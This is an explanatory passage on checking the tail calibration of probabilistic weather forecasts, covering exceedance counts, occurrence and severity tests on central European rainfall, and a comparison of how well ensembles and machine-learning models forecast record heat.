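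For some errors, this kind of check needs much less data than a comparison of Brier scores. In 300 cases, the expected number of exceedances of 50 under the rival forecast is 0.0095, so a single one is enough to reject it at the 1 percent level. Under the true distribution, the chance of at least one is 87 percent. The Brier score comparison needed about 2,400 cases because it depends on squared differences between small probabilities, while the count depends on their ratio.

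Allen and colleagues applied the check to one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, 81,548 cases in total. They compared the raw European ensemble, a smoothed version of it, and two statistically corrected versions. The corrected versions used a logistic distribution and a GEV distribution, each with the probability of negative rainfall moved to zero. The thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 0.97, 0.99 and 0.995 quantiles of past rainfall.

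The logistic version's tail was far too light, while the GEV version's tail looked well calibrated in the plots. But the logistic version's CRPS was about 1 percent better, and both versions were fairly well calibrated overall. Someone using only these overall results would have chosen the logistic version or treated the two as equal.

The formal tests were less clear. At 10 and 15 mm, the other three forecasts failed the tests of both occurrence and severity, with p-values of practically zero. The GEV version's p-values were:

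| Test | 5 mm | 10 mm | 15 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Severity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |

These tests treat all cases as independent, although neighbouring stations often get the same rain, so the p-values are too small. The GEV version's failures are therefore weaker evidence than the p-values suggest. The severity test also has only roughly 400 exceedances at 15 mm, compared with about 2,400 at 5 mm, which makes any error harder to detect at the higher threshold.

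Tail calibration can't replace a score, and neither can a count of exceedances, because a forecaster who always gives the correct long-run distribution will pass both checks. That forecaster would fail if the statistician divided the cases into groups, for instance by season or forecast rainfall, and checked calibration in each one. But each group has fewer exceedances, so the grouped check can't reach as far into the tail.

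Both parts of the check are necessary. If a forecaster predicts high risk on the right number of days, but the wrong ones, the occurrence ratio can still be 1 because the errors cancel in the sum. The severity check reveals the problem, because large excesses occur on days when the forecast gave them almost no probability.

Wessel and colleagues, who trained wind forecasts to have calibrated tails, define tail calibration at a fixed threshold instead of in the limit as the threshold rises. They consider the difference largely irrelevant in practice, since every real check uses a finite threshold. That is true for warnings at a known wind speed, but the difference matters for extrapolation, because a forecast can be calibrated at every threshold with enough data to check it and still be wrong at higher ones, as the mixture with λ = 0.001 would be.

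In the 2026 study of record heat, the raw European ensemble had an occurrence ratio of 1.48 for records three days ahead, so records occurred about 1.5 times as often as it forecast. The ratio was about 0.97 for WeatherNext 2 and between 0.94 and 0.96 for GenCast, and both models also got the severity of extremes nearly right. Temperature suits this kind of comparison because it varies smoothly and gives large samples. The researchers warn that there may be too few events to make the same comparison for tropical cyclones or extreme rainfall.
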